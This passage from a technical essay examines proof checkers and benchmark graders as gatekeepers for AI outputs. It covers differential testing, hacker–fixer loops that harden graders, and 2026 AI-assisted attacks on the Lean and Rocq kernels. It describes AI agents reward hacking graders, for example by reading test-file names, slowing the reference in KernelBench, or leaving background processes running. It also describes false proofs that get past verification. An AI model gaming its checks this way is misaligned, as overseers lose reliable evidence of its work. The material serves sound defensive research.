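Three of the six, vow-lean-kernel, lazylean and nanoclo, accept two, three and two invalid proofs. If their errors were spread at random over the 97 tests, the chance that all three would accept the same invalid proof, as they did, would be about 1 in 800. I wouldn't give that figure much weight, because the tests aren't a random sample and I picked out this overlap after seeing the results. The most likely explanation is still that nested types are hard to implement and different programmers get the same parts wrong.

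Some checkers are also derived from others. The Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean derives from the official C++ kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. According to the Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, another experimental checker began as a copy of nanoda. The number of checkers that agree therefore overstates the number of separate judgements.

### Requiring every checker to accept

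So far, people have used the checkers for testing, comparing them before deployment to find and repair errors. A gatekeeper can also run several checkers on every output and release it only if all of them accept it. Rute suggested something similar for users who want more assurance about AI-generated proofs. These two uses depend on different things.

Let A1 be the set of bad inputs that the first checker accepts, and A2 the set that the second accepts. If the gatekeeper requires both checkers to accept an input, the bad inputs it lets through are exactly those in A1 ∩ A2. When this intersection is empty, no bad input gets through, however many bugs each checker has, but if it contains even one input, the generator may find it.

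Comparing two checkers before deployment detects only the bad inputs that exactly one of them accepts, since only those cause a disagreement. A gatekeeper that requires both checkers to accept would block those inputs anyway, but it would let through the bad inputs in A1 ∩ A2, which cause no disagreement. Disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone, as Lean's developers point out in slides from June 2026, but agreement can't rule out a shared false acceptance. In 2026, Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted the same invalid proof.

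The two checkers don't need to have the same bug for this to happen. Suppose, as an invented example, that both can settle a statement by calculating whether it is true. The first checker gets one large multiplication wrong. The second counts the letter "é" as two letters. Now take these statements:

- The multiplication has the wrong result that the first checker computes. Only the first checker accepts this.
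- The text "é" has two letters. Only the second checker accepts this.
- At least one of the two statements above is true. Both checkers accept this, although it is false.

The first checker accepts the combined statement because of its multiplication bug, and the second accepts it because of its counting bug. The two bugs are unrelated, and ordinary differential testing with the first two statements would show only disagreements. Repairing either bug would make one checker reject the combined statement, which is the main reason differential testing still helps a gatekeeper that requires every checker to accept.

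Multiplying two checkers' error rates gives the rate at which both wrongly accept the same bad input, provided that inputs arrive at random and the checkers' errors are statistically independent. Under those conditions, if each checker wrongly accepts one bad input in 100,000, both will accept only one in 10 billion. But a generator optimized for acceptance does not produce random inputs, and there is good evidence that checkers' errors are not independent even when inputs are random.

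The evidence comes from N-version programming, an idea from the 1970s in which several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently by running 27 versions, written separately from one specification, on a million inputs each. It rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level, in a passage quoted by Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded systems. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than expected.

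Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that some critics had misdescribed their work. They said they had examined one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures, and had explicitly limited their original conclusion to the problem they had programmed. This seems a fair defence. The result undermines any safety estimate that multiplies the versions' failure rates together, though a second version can still be useful.

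A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be without any shared code. Suppose that one bad input in 1,000 is tricky, and that each checker has a 1 in 100 chance of accepting a tricky one and never accepts the others. Each checker's overall error rate is then 1 in 100,000, as before. But both checkers accept one bad input in 10 million, which is a thousand times more than multiplication predicts. In general, if p(x) is the chance that a separately written checker wrongly accepts the bad input x, the expected rate at which two of them accept is

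average of p(x)² = (average of p(x))² + variance of p(x).

Multiplication gives only the first term. The second term is zero only if every bad input is equally difficult, which is rarely true. Hardware engineers can rely more on duplicates because parts often wear out at different times, whereas a design error is present in every copy from the start.

To show by direct measurement, with 95 percent confidence, that the joint error rate is below 1 in 10 billion, testers would need to run about 30 billion random bad inputs without a joint acceptance. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

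If a gatekeeper uses several checkers, it should require all of them to accept, rather than a majority. With a two-out-of-three vote, an attacker only has to fool any two of them, so the gatekeeper can release an output that its best checker alone would have stopped. Requiring unanimity never adds a false acceptance by the checking rules, but it does add wrong rejections. For example, lean4lean wrongly rejected 7 of the Arena's 150 valid proofs. Each extra checker is also another program that reads hostile input, so it should run in isolation from the others.

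Writing the extra checkers used to be the main obstacle to differential testing. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write and people have begun to experiment with many versions of one specification. This probably makes differential testing more attractive, but I would be cautious about treating ten checkers from one model as independent, because they may share that model's mistakes, and so may a generator from the same family.

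### Adding an attacker

Differential testing finds a disagreement between two proof checkers only if some input triggers it. Random files rarely get as far as the rules on which the checkers differ, and the Arena's tests cover errors that someone has already thought of. A language-model agent can read both programs, find a rule that they implement differently, and write a proof that depends on the difference. It can also collect bugs from each checker and try to combine them into a false proof that both accept, as in the example with the multiplication and the letter "é". Ordinary comparison can't detect such a proof because the checkers agree on it.

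Differential testing lets the attacker easily judge its own attempts. When one checker accepts a candidate and the other rejects it, the attacker can investigate the disagreement without waiting for a person. The second program can be an older or newer version of the same checker, as in Anthropic's benchmark, which compared code before and after a fix. It can also be the program that later runs the accepted output, if that program might interpret the output differently from the checker.

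Rewarding an attacker for every disagreement is risky, though, because the attacker can collect endless harmless ones, like the 30 corner cases in the Arena. It is better to use disagreements as leads and give full credit only for an accepted proof of a false statement. Such a proof also reveals an error when both checkers accept it, and comparing the checkers would miss that error.

If the gatekeeper reports which checker rejected an output, the generator can learn to fool one checker at a time and then try to combine those methods to fool them all. A single joint verdict makes that harder, so the gatekeeper should send the separate verdicts to the people who repair the checkers, not to the generator.

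## Repairing the checker: loops that alternate attack and patch

After a tester confirms a false acceptance, someone has to repair the checker, and then the attack starts again. In a hacker–fixer loop, language models do both the attacking and the repairing.

Researchers have so far tried these loops mainly on automatic graders for AI benchmarks. A benchmark gives an AI agent a task, such as repairing a program, and a test script checks whether the agent succeeded. Developers also use such scripts to reward models during training, so the scripts face much the same pressure as a gatekeeper's checker.

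Many of the scripts are easy to fool. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models try to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks. The models succeeded on 323 of them without seeing the scripts. On one task, an agent had to write a program that diagnoses failing disks from their sensor data. Its program ignored the data and took the diagnosis from the names of the test files.

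In October an overlapping team published a successor, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which reports 409 exploitable tasks out of 1,860. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), the published collection of the attacks, reports 331. All three papers give the same total of 3,632 successful attacks, so they are probably different counts of the same evidence rather than independent audits. The counts of 323 and 409 differ only in the Terminal Bench family of benchmarks, perhaps because the teams treated tasks that occur in several benchmarks differently.

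Any such count also depends on the attacker. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found that Claude Sonnet 4 could fool the tests on 11 of 49 software-repair tasks. The newer Sonnet 5.5 fooled them on about 28.

### The loop step by step

The June 2026 version by Zhong and colleagues works like this:

1. Precheck. A model called the solver attempts the task honestly, up to four times. If it never passes, the loop skips the task, because a failure after a later patch would mean nothing.
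2. Attack. The attacker tries to get full marks without doing the task. It has three attempts per round and can read summaries of the ones that failed.
3. Patch. The fixer reads the successful attack and the checker's code, then edits the checker. If it decides that the attacker really solved the task, it leaves the checker alone.
4. Validate. The solver attempts the task against the patched checker. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and shows the fixer what went wrong.
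5. Stop. The loop ends when all three attacks in a round fail, or after ten rounds.

A task that ends with three failed attacks gets the label "robust", which means only that this attacker found nothing more within its budget. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a similar loop for written grading criteria, but that loop discards an attack that scores nothing instead of counting it as evidence of robustness.

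The validation step guards against fixes that forbid too much, which is the easiest way to stop an attack. In the invented example of a proof checker that lets a line cite itself, a good fixer would add a test that the cited line comes earlier. A careless one could ban repeated lines altogether, which would stop the false proof of 0 = 1 but also reject valid proofs. Validation will expose this mistake only if the solver's own proof repeats a line.

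### Source access and shared patches

The attacker in the loop can read the checker's source code but can't edit it. This gives it an advantage over the agents that Zhong and colleagues wanted to protect the scripts against, which never see the source. After eight rounds the attacker loses this access, so the last rounds test the checker against the kind of attacker it is meant to stop.

An attack on KernelBench shows why source access helps attackers. The benchmark measures how much a submission speeds up a program that runs on graphics chips. The score is the reference program's running time divided by the submission's. An attacker that had read this formula in the source realized that slowing down the reference would also raise the score, and got a reported speedup of more than 93,000 times. Attackers with source access did this twice, while none of the 49 attempts without it did.

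KernelBench tasks all use the same grading code, so a hole in that code appears in every task. Zhong and colleagues therefore gave the fixers a shared pool of patches. A fixer that finds a general repair adds it to the pool, and the fixers working on other tasks import it. Fixers on 45 tasks added 171 changes to the pool. The final grader for the first task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from the first task itself.

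### The June results

Gemini 3 Flash served as both attacker and fixer. The researchers then attacked the patched graders with stronger models, mainly Gemini 3.1 Pro, in what they call a weak-to-strong test. This test matters for a gatekeeper because the generator may be stronger than any model the operators could use to harden the checker.

For KernelBench, the researchers collected 15 known exploit strategies from public reports and had Gemini 3.1 Pro carry them out. Its success rate fell from 62 percent on the original grader to 0 percent on the final one. When the models had to think of their own attacks, Gemini's rate fell from 76 to 0 percent and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 61 to 0 percent.

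These zeros are less reassuring than they look. The researchers collected the attackers' submissions once and rescored them against every version of the grader. They argue that attackers who see neither the source nor a verdict would have submitted the same programs to each version. That is right for such attackers, but a generator in training gets a verdict on every output and can adapt. Also, the attacker in the loop, which could read the source, was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds.

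The loop did less well on Terminal Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks. On 77 tasks, the success rate of known exploits fell from 50 to 39 percent. The success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks fell from 39 to 17 percent, but on 30 percent of the tasks, at least one of its three attempts still succeeded. The known exploits mostly hijack a program that the grading script relies on. The most successful kind leaves a process running in the background to interfere once grading starts, and it still worked in 73 percent of attempts after hardening.

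Zhong and colleagues also ran the loop without source access. The patches then raised the success rate of the known exploits from 43 to 51 percent, not counting attacks that a judge model identified as honest solutions. According to the researchers, the attacker never tried this class of exploit without the source, so nobody patched it, while the patches for other attacks added more commands for the exploits to hijack. A gatekeeper therefore has good reason to count the code that a patch adds as new attack surface.

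Some tasks can't be repaired by changing the grader. One requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. The grader runs in a container without access to the underlying disk, and inside that container thorough and ordinary deletion leave the same traces.

### A patch that blocked an honest method

The KernelBench run also produced an over-restrictive patch. To save effort, the researchers validated patches there with a fixed reference solution instead of a solver model. The task instructions demonstrate PyTorch's standard function for compiling custom code for graphics chips, but the reference solution never used it. The fixers disabled a module that this function needs while blocking attacks that inspect the running grader. The reference solution still passed, so the loop accepted the patch. Every honest submission from Gemini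 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 failed the final grader.

In round 11, one fixer wrote its own small test, noticed the problem and narrowed the restriction. Gemini's honest pass rate recovered to 94 percent. Over the next two rounds, the fixer imported the broad version from the shared pool again and undid the improvement, which shows that a pool can spread mistakes as well as repairs.

The headline result depends on a correction made after the loop had finished. The researchers showed a fixer an honest submission that had failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The fixer removed the restriction and a second one, which had broken honest programs that manage their own connection to a maths library. Honest pass rates rose to 98 percent for Gemini and 92 percent for Opus, and attack success on the final grader stayed at zero.

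The same correction worked much worse on the grader from round 5. It raised the success rate of Gemini's known exploits from 5 to 41 percent, and of its own attacks from 0 to 61 percent. At that stage, the excessive restrictions had been blocking many of the attacks. A low attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the honest pass rate.

Patches also made graders too strict on Terminal Bench, even though a solver model checked every patch. Gemini's honest pass rate fell from 76 to 65 percent. On one task, the fixer made the grader compare the submission's intermediate calculations with a reference. This stopped agents from faking success, but it also ruled out honest solutions that changed the formula in acceptable ways.

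### A separate grader and three gates

The October version by Zeng and colleagues begins by moving the grader out of the agent's workspace. Before any attack, the system runs the reference solution in a throwaway copy of the workspace, records which files change, and builds a list of outputs from them. The grader then runs in a fresh environment that receives only the files on the list. An agent can still tamper with programs in its own workspace, but the grader won't use them unless they are on the list.

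The first list is deliberately generous and usually includes the whole working directory, so the fixer can shorten it later. Developers also use this kind of separation in real training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading submitted code in a separate environment so that changes to the model's workspace can't carry over into the grader. Voss suggests checking Lean proofs on a machine that never ran the code behind them, for the same reason.

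In this version, the attacker can read the source and the list of outputs throughout. Each patch has to pass three gates:

- Patch review. A model compares the old and new checkers and blocks patches that weaken tests, hide them or change what counts as success.
- Replay. The system reruns a stored collection of honest solutions, and all of them must pass.
- Fresh solve. A solver that has seen neither the source nor the reference solution must complete the task. Its solution then joins the stored collection.

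The fresh solve can catch errors that replay misses. On a task that asked for an image classifier, a fixer cut the list of outputs down to the expected files. All 11 stored solutions still passed, but the fresh solver's solution failed because part of its program was in an extra file that was no longer on the list. The fixer added that file to the list and kept the rest of the patch. This was the same kind of mistake as the one on KernelBench, but here the loop corrected it within the round.

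### The October results

Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna to harden 102 Terminal Bench tasks and tested the graders with three stronger models: GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had three attempts per task under each condition. An attack counted only if it earned full marks and Sol, as judge, confirmed that it was cheating. The researchers had selected tasks that Luna could both solve and exploit, so the starting rates are higher than for Terminal Bench as a whole.

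The following table gives Opus 5's results as percentages of all attempts. The model had hints from public reports for the attacks in the "Known exploits" column, but had to find its own exploits in the other two attack columns.

| Version of the graders | Own attacks, no source | Known exploits, no source | Own attacks, with source | Honest solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 | 93.1 |
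| After separation | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| Round 2 | 18.3 | 10.5 | 76.8 | 92.8 |
| Round 5 | 13.1 | 7.2 | 72.9 | 91.8 |
| Round 10 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 67.0 | 91.5 |
| Round 15 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 | 91.2 |

Separation accounted for most of the improvement against attackers without the source, while the loop accounted for nearly all of it against the attacker that could read the source. After round 5, the success rate without the source barely changed, but the rate with the source fell by another ten points. Someone who tested only with attackers that lacked the source would have thought the repairs were almost finished.

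For a gatekeeper, the column with source access is more relevant, since the code of the main proof assistants is public. With the source, Opus 5 still fooled the final graders in 63.1 percent of attempts, and at least one of its three attempts succeeded on 71.6 percent of tasks. Sol fooled them in 49.3 percent of attempts and Gemini in 40.2 percent. A weaker model can evidently remove many of the holes that a stronger one would use, but in this experiment many remained.

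The results on two other collections were similar. On 53 KernelBench tasks, the final attack success rates without the source were zero for Sol and Opus 5 and 1.9 percent for Gemini. With the source, Opus 5 still succeeded in 81.1 percent of attempts, down from 98.1. On 155 automatically generated tasks from the SETA collection, Opus 5's attack success rate fell from 90.1 to 35.1 percent without the source and from 98.9 to 74.2 percent with it. Honest solving fell more on SETA, where Gemini's rate dropped from 92.5 to 84.5 percent.

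The loop is cheap to run. Zeng and colleagues estimate that model calls cost about $1.45 per Terminal Bench task and $4.42 per KernelBench task, excluding some reviews and judgements. A gatekeeper's operators could spend thousands of times as much on a single checker.

### Which parts of the loop matter

Zeng and colleagues reran the Terminal Bench experiment with parts of the loop removed. They also tried a one-off repair, in which the attacker had up to 45 attempts on the separated grader to collect up to 15 successful attacks, and the fixer then dealt with them all in a single repair. The table again gives percentages of Opus 5's attempts.

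| Version | Own attacks, no source | Own attacks, with source | Honest solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop | 12.1 | 63.1 | 91.2 |
| Attacker in the loop can't read the source | 25.8 | 91.2 | 93.8 |
| Fixer can't change the list of outputs | 24.2 | 86.6 | 93.8 |
| No separation | 33.3 | 92.8 | 91.2 |
| No replay | 9.5 | 65.7 | 87.6 |
| No fresh solve | 9.8 | 73.2 | 91.5 |
| No patch review | 13.7 | 66.3 | 93.5 |
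| None of the three gates | 7.5 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| One-off repair, with gates | 24.5 | 83.3 | 93.8 |
| One-off repair, without gates | 18.6 | 72.5 | 83.0 |

Of the features that take no extra effort to copy, giving the attacker the checker's source code makes the biggest difference. When the attacker in the loop lacked the source, 15 rounds of attack and repair lowered the success rate of a source-reading attacker only from 96.1 to 91.2 percent. A gatekeeper's operators already have their checker's source, so they should give it to the attacker.

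Removing all three gates lowered honest solving by 20 points. It also lowered attack success a little, presumably because a grader that rejects more of everything also rejects more attacks. The evidence for each gate on its own is weaker, because each row rests on about 300 attempts and differences of three or four points could be chance. Removing replay was the only single removal that seems to have reduced honest solving, and even that result is uncertain. The gates probably catch many of the same bad patches.

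Attacking the repaired checker seems to improve it more than collecting further attacks on the original. The full loop ended with a better result than one-off repair, but it cost about six times as much, so the extra work could explain that difference. However, after only two rounds, with at most six attack attempts per task, the loop had already cut the success rate of source-reading attacks to 76.8 percent. One-off repair with gates reached only 83.3 percent after up to 45 attempts.

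A task about a bug in the astronomy library Astropy shows why. The first attack replaced the genuine tests with the agent's own, so the fixer let only one file through to the grader. The next attack disabled a comparison function that the tests borrowed from another library, so the fixer wrote its own. A third attack overwrote that function, and the fixer moved the comparison into the tests themselves. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases or ended the tests early. The one-off repair had also added new tests, but they still used the borrowed comparison function. Given the source, Opus 5 fooled the one-off repair in all three attempts and the loop's final version in none. Nobody could have collected the third attack in advance, because the function it overwrote did not exist until the fixer wrote it.

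### Checking that a repair works

A fixer can also produce a patch that does nothing, or one that rejects the correct answer. Rajan measured how often this happens on software-repair tasks, where the developers' fix provides an example of a correct answer. A model wrote new tests that were supposed to block known exploits. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the developers' fix. Some of these had trivial faults, such as a wrong file path, and others required the opposite of what the documentation described.

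Asking another model whether the repair worked did not help much. In one run, a judge model classified 7 of 8 exploitable tasks as repaired, but when Rajan ran the new tests on both the exploits and the developers' fixes, he found that only one was. The lesson is to replay every exploit and every known valid output after each patch, and not to rely on a model's opinion when running the tests can answer the question.

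Judging the attacks has the same problem. When Rajan didn't show the attacker the correct fix, 31 percent of the attacker's successful "exploits" were that fix. A fixer that blocked these would make the checker worse. The attack success rates in Zeng and colleagues' study depend on a model's judgement of what counts as cheating, so they may include similar errors.

Rajan also supplemented the attack step with a simple program that damaged correct outputs in known ways, for example by scaling the numbers or shuffling rows, instead of asking a model to cheat. Of 40 scientific graders, 5 accepted a clearly wrong output. An AI attacker had completed runs on four of those five and fooled none of them. A program could damage valid proofs in the same way, as long as each change is certain to make the proof invalid.

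### Repair while the model is training

The loops described so far finish before anyone trains a model against the checker. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, repaired the graders during training instead. They fine-tuned a small model on data that included examples of cheating, then trained it on 256 programming tasks. When a passing submission showed signs of an exploit, a larger model wrote a patch for the grader. The system adopted the patch only if the task was unchanged, the exploit now failed and known valid solutions still passed. The suspicious submission kept its reward, so the model gained nothing by disguising what it was doing.

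Without countermeasures, 36.9 percent of submissions during training were exploits. Repairing the checker during training cut this to 0.06 percent. It also raised the share of new tasks that the model solved without exploits in at least one of eight attempts from 21.7 to 46.7 percent.

Repairs made only before training fixed 9 of the 256 tasks and did not reduce cheating. When Lu and colleagues copied these repairs to similar tasks, they fixed 192 tasks before training, and exploits fell to 0.05 percent. Sharing the patches therefore affected the amount of cheating more than their timing did. Lu and colleagues conclude that hardening in advance misses holes that a model finds only as it improves, but their data support a weaker claim. The 64 tasks left unfixed had holes that the untrained model had not found, and a gatekeeper's operators should worry about those.

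The system also raised 448 false alarms, in which a valid solution triggered a repair, and its gates rejected every resulting patch. Lu and colleagues argue that this should happen because such a patch could pass the gates only by rejecting one valid solution and accepting another that behaves the same. This argument assumes that the patched tests treat all valid solutions alike. The KernelBench patch violated this assumption by accepting the reference but rejecting valid programs that used a different function.

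Repairing a checker late removes the reward for an exploit but not the model's habit of looking for one. When Lu and colleagues began patching the tasks of a model that had already learned to cheat, the exploit rate on those tasks fell from 88.3 percent to zero within two training steps. On new tasks with unpatched graders, however, the model still cheated in 85.7 percent of attempts at the end of training.

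### How far a test script resembles a proof checker

A test script and a proof checker both apply fixed rules to the output of a system that may be optimizing for acceptance, and attackers look for similar weaknesses in both. Many of the exploits in these studies tamper with a file, tool or clock that the tests depend on, rather than the tests themselves. Carneiro's attack on SafeVerify likewise used an imported file rather than an error in Lean's kernel. Rajan also found a benchmark task that asked for a Lean proof and accepted one whose code had switched off the kernel's check. Separating the grader, limiting what it receives and giving the attacker the source code should therefore also help with the code around a kernel.

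The success rates don't carry over to a gatekeeper built on Lean, though. They are averages over many Terminal Bench tasks, each of which has its own script with its own holes, while the gatekeeper uses one kernel for every theorem. If that kernel has a serious soundness bug, the attack success rate may be zero until someone finds the bug and close to 100 percent afterwards.

Test scripts also try a program on only a few inputs, so they can't establish what it does on the rest, and isolating them doesn't fix this. Lu and colleagues studied 32 tasks whose graders were already well isolated but tested only two or three cases. Further isolation repaired none of them, while adding test cases repaired 30. Even the added cases can't cover every input. A valid proof covers all the cases in its theorem, so a correct proof checker doesn't have this gap, although the theorem may still fail to express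 what people wanted.

A patch to a proof checker should be easier to validate than a patch to a benchmark task's checker. Lean's main mathematics library contains far more valid proofs to replay than the dozen or so solutions stored for a typical benchmark task. Rejecting an unusual but valid proof also does less harm, because the generator can often prove the same theorem in a more ordinary way.

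Many graders also have to run the submission, whereas a proof kernel only reads the proof as data. KernelBench, for example, must execute a program to measure its speed, which gives hostile code a chance to act during grading. An interpreter for a restricted format is closer to these graders, since its purpose is to run what it accepts.

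## AI attacks on the kernels of Lean and Rocq in 2026

In 2026, people also used AI models to attack proof kernels. The main targets were the kernels of Lean and Rocq (a proof assistant formerly called Coq) and two separately developed checkers for Lean proofs, nanoda and lean4lean. In Lean and Rocq, False is a statement that has no valid proof, so a checker that accepts a proof of False has a soundness bug.

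### A damaged number and the Comparator tool

The first notable attack of the year seems to have been made by a person without AI help. In January, Hanson posted a short Lean file that "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem (*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, 2026). While Lean was processing the file, a program in it passed the kernel a damaged value labelled as a natural number. The kernel's fast built-in arithmetic relies on such values being well formed. Given the damaged one, it confirmed that the number was neither above a certain bound nor at or below it, which is a contradiction.

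SafeVerify and lean4checker, which reruns the kernel on compiled files, both accepted the file. Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for possibly dishonest proofs, rejected it. Comparator takes the submission and a trusted challenge file that states the theorem with the proof left blank. It compiles the submission in a sandbox with restricted file access and no network, writes the result out as text, and reads the text back in. It then checks that the submission proves the theorem in the challenge using only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. Writing the damaged number as text turned it into an ordinary number, so the proof stopped working.

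Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, said in the same discussion that Comparator treats even compiled files as malicious. Lean loads a compiled file directly into memory, so whoever wrote the file controls part of the checker's memory from the start. Böving described everyday Lean as a fast version for well-meaning users and said its weaknesses against hostile users are systemic and perhaps unfixable. He suspected that similar tricks would work on Rocq's kernel.

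SafeVerify's author published a fix within six hours. The tool was supposed to ban the kind of definition that Hanson had used, but it looked for such definitions only after an earlier step had removed them. Comparator's design avoids this family of attacks. Böving claimed that nobody could trick it without finding a bug in how the kernel handles well-formed input.

### Three days with Claude Opus 4.6

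In March, the computer scientist Tristan Stérin spent about 72 hours running Claude Opus 4.6 against the kernels, with expert hints. The model found seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel.

Until then, people had found about one such bug a year in Rocq. The jump to seven in three days partly reflects how little anyone had searched before. The old rate mostly measured how often people came across these bugs, and a kernel can have many bugs that honest users never encounter.

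The counts of seven and zero don't show that Lean's kernel was better than Rocq's. Stérin pointed out that his hints for Rocq were better, so the model may have had less guidance on where to look in Lean. Hints can matter a great deal, as they did in Anthropic's benchmark of logic bugs.

### One false proof, two unrelated bugs

Despite the official kernel's earlier clean result, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's developers released a fix on July 22. The kernel rejected definitions and theorems that contained free variables, which are variables that nothing in the expression introduces, but it did not check for them in opaque declarations, whose contents Lean normally hides from later proofs. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker had to run a program in the same process as the kernel to use the bug. Such a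 program already had more direct ways of getting bad proofs accepted, and Comparator was not vulnerable.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, a famous open problem, is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted the disproof.

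Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The kernel mishandled nested types, such as trees whose nodes contain lists of trees. To process such a definition, the kernel builds an auxiliary type to replace "list of trees" and checks the auxiliary type.

"List" has one parameter, the type of its elements. Some types have phantom parameters, which none of their data fields mention. When the kernel built an auxiliary type from such a type, the value given for the phantom parameter was lost because nothing in the new type referred to it. The kernel then checked only the auxiliary type, so an attacker could use an invalid expression as the missing value and go on to prove False.

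In ordinary use, the part of Lean that reads source code checks these values first and would catch the invalid one. The attacker therefore has to send the definition directly to the kernel with a metaprogram, a program that runs while Lean processes the file. The earlier check gives a gatekeeper little protection, because its generator can write metaprograms too. The gatekeeper could ban metaprograms in submissions, but the program that enforces the ban would then be part of the trusted base.

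Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust, did check the value, but it had a different bug in how it handled projections. A projection takes one field out of a structure, such as the first coordinate of a pair, and records what type the structure should have. The older version of nanoda didn't verify the recorded type. Kumar's proof used an invalid expression that the official kernel never checked and nanoda wrongly accepted.

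Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey fixed it, a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs. If the model did see the report, the published repair to one checker helped it fool two checkers. Operators who rely on several checkers therefore need to update all of them quickly.

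De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs. Needing a second bug did make the attack harder, but a single AI-assisted project still succeeded, so operators shouldn't treat that requirement as much of a barrier to a capable generator.

Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its author, Mario Carneiro, had ported that part of the code. De Moura expected that finishing the formal verification of lean4lean would have exposed the error.

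### How people noticed

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz file to a small proof of False and reported it as issue 14576. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later and released it the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the bug could be exploited even against Comparator. Writing a damaged number out as text repairs it, but the Collatz proof was a well-formed file containing a bad expression, which is still there after the proof is written out as text.

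The repair took only an hour, which is very fast, but the false proof had been public for three days by then. It attracted attention because it supposedly settled a famous problem. If a generator had used the same bug to "prove" that a controller for an electricity grid is safe, nobody would have found the theorem surprising, and people might never have looked at the proof.

When a kernel bug is discovered late, operators also have to deal with the outputs the gatekeeper has already released. They can recheck the old proofs with the repaired kernel, but this only identifies which outputs should have been stopped. A gatekeeper should at least keep every accepted proof so that operators can recheck them.

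### A conflicting advisory

In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026), a security advisory sent to a public mailing list on August 2, Jonathan Brossard attributes the false proof to the Lean kernel's failure to check the structure type in a projection. Lean's developers say that error was in nanoda and attribute the kernel's failure to the unchecked phantom parameters. Brossard also treats nanoda's acceptance of the proof as evidence that independent checking did not help against this flaw, but he does not mention that nanoda had its own bug. He reports that no stable release contained the fix, although Lean 4.32.2 had come out on July 28.

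The developers' account is more reliable on all three points, because they wrote the repair and published the dated releases. The confusion about projections is understandable, because Lean's developers later added a check on projections to the official kernel as well, though they listed it as a precaution.

Brossard built a separate demonstration that proved 0 = 1 without any extra axioms, and rerunning the kernel on the finished proof did not catch the error. The developers also found that a recheck misses the bug. Brossard noted that the Lean project had no published security policy and had not enabled private vulnerability reporting. This is a weakness for a checker that people want to use on hostile input, because attackers can learn of a bug from a public report before users have had time to update.

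### What the March run missed

The bug described in Brossard's advisory was probably already in Lean's official kernel when Stérin ran his test in March. The advisory lists every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as vulnerable, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.28.0* (2026) dates version 4.28.0 to February 17.

The missing check probably dates from before the test. The advisory's range of versions may be unreliable, since the advisory contains other errors, but lean4lean is independent evidence for the earlier date. It shared the bug because Carneiro had copied the official kernel's method, and he was already developing lean4lean in 2025.

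If so, Claude Opus 4.6 searched Lean's kernel for three days with expert hints, found nothing, and missed a serious bug that an AI-assisted attack exploited four months later. The run was still useful because it exposed ten proofs of False elsewhere. But if a gatekeeper's operators had stopped testing after a clean 72-hour run, they would have put the gatekeeper into use with the bug.

### Twelve changes in Lean 4.33.0

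After issue 14576, the developers searched the surrounding code for similar errors. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated August 10, lists twelve changes to the kernel and the code around it, and indicates for six of them whether they affected Comparator users.

| Developers' assessment | Changes |
|---|---|
| Soundness bug, affected Comparator users | Unchecked values for phantom parameters (issue 14576); failure to recognize that some types might be propositions |
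| Soundness bug, did not affect Comparator users | Free variables in opaque declarations (Hulin's bug); an error in the module system; names that clashed with the kernel's own names for nested types |
| Possible soundness bug, did not affect Comparator users | More checks against free variables |
| Not a known soundness bug | A stricter rule for some recursive definitions; more simplification when the kernel processes new types |
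| Hardening | Four extra checks, on nested types, on projections, on the kernel's internal invariants and on local variables |

Comparator would therefore have stopped attacks through three of the five definite soundness bugs. The other two were errors in how the kernel applied Lean's rules, which isolation cannot fix. According to the release notes, an external checker such as nanoda could stop proofs that exploited them.

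At least three of the twelve changes concern nested types, which also account for most of the wrong acceptances in the Lean Kernel Arena. Breitner has argued that the theory behind these types is sound and that the problems come from the complicated bookkeeping needed to implement it.

### An audit with OpenAI's models

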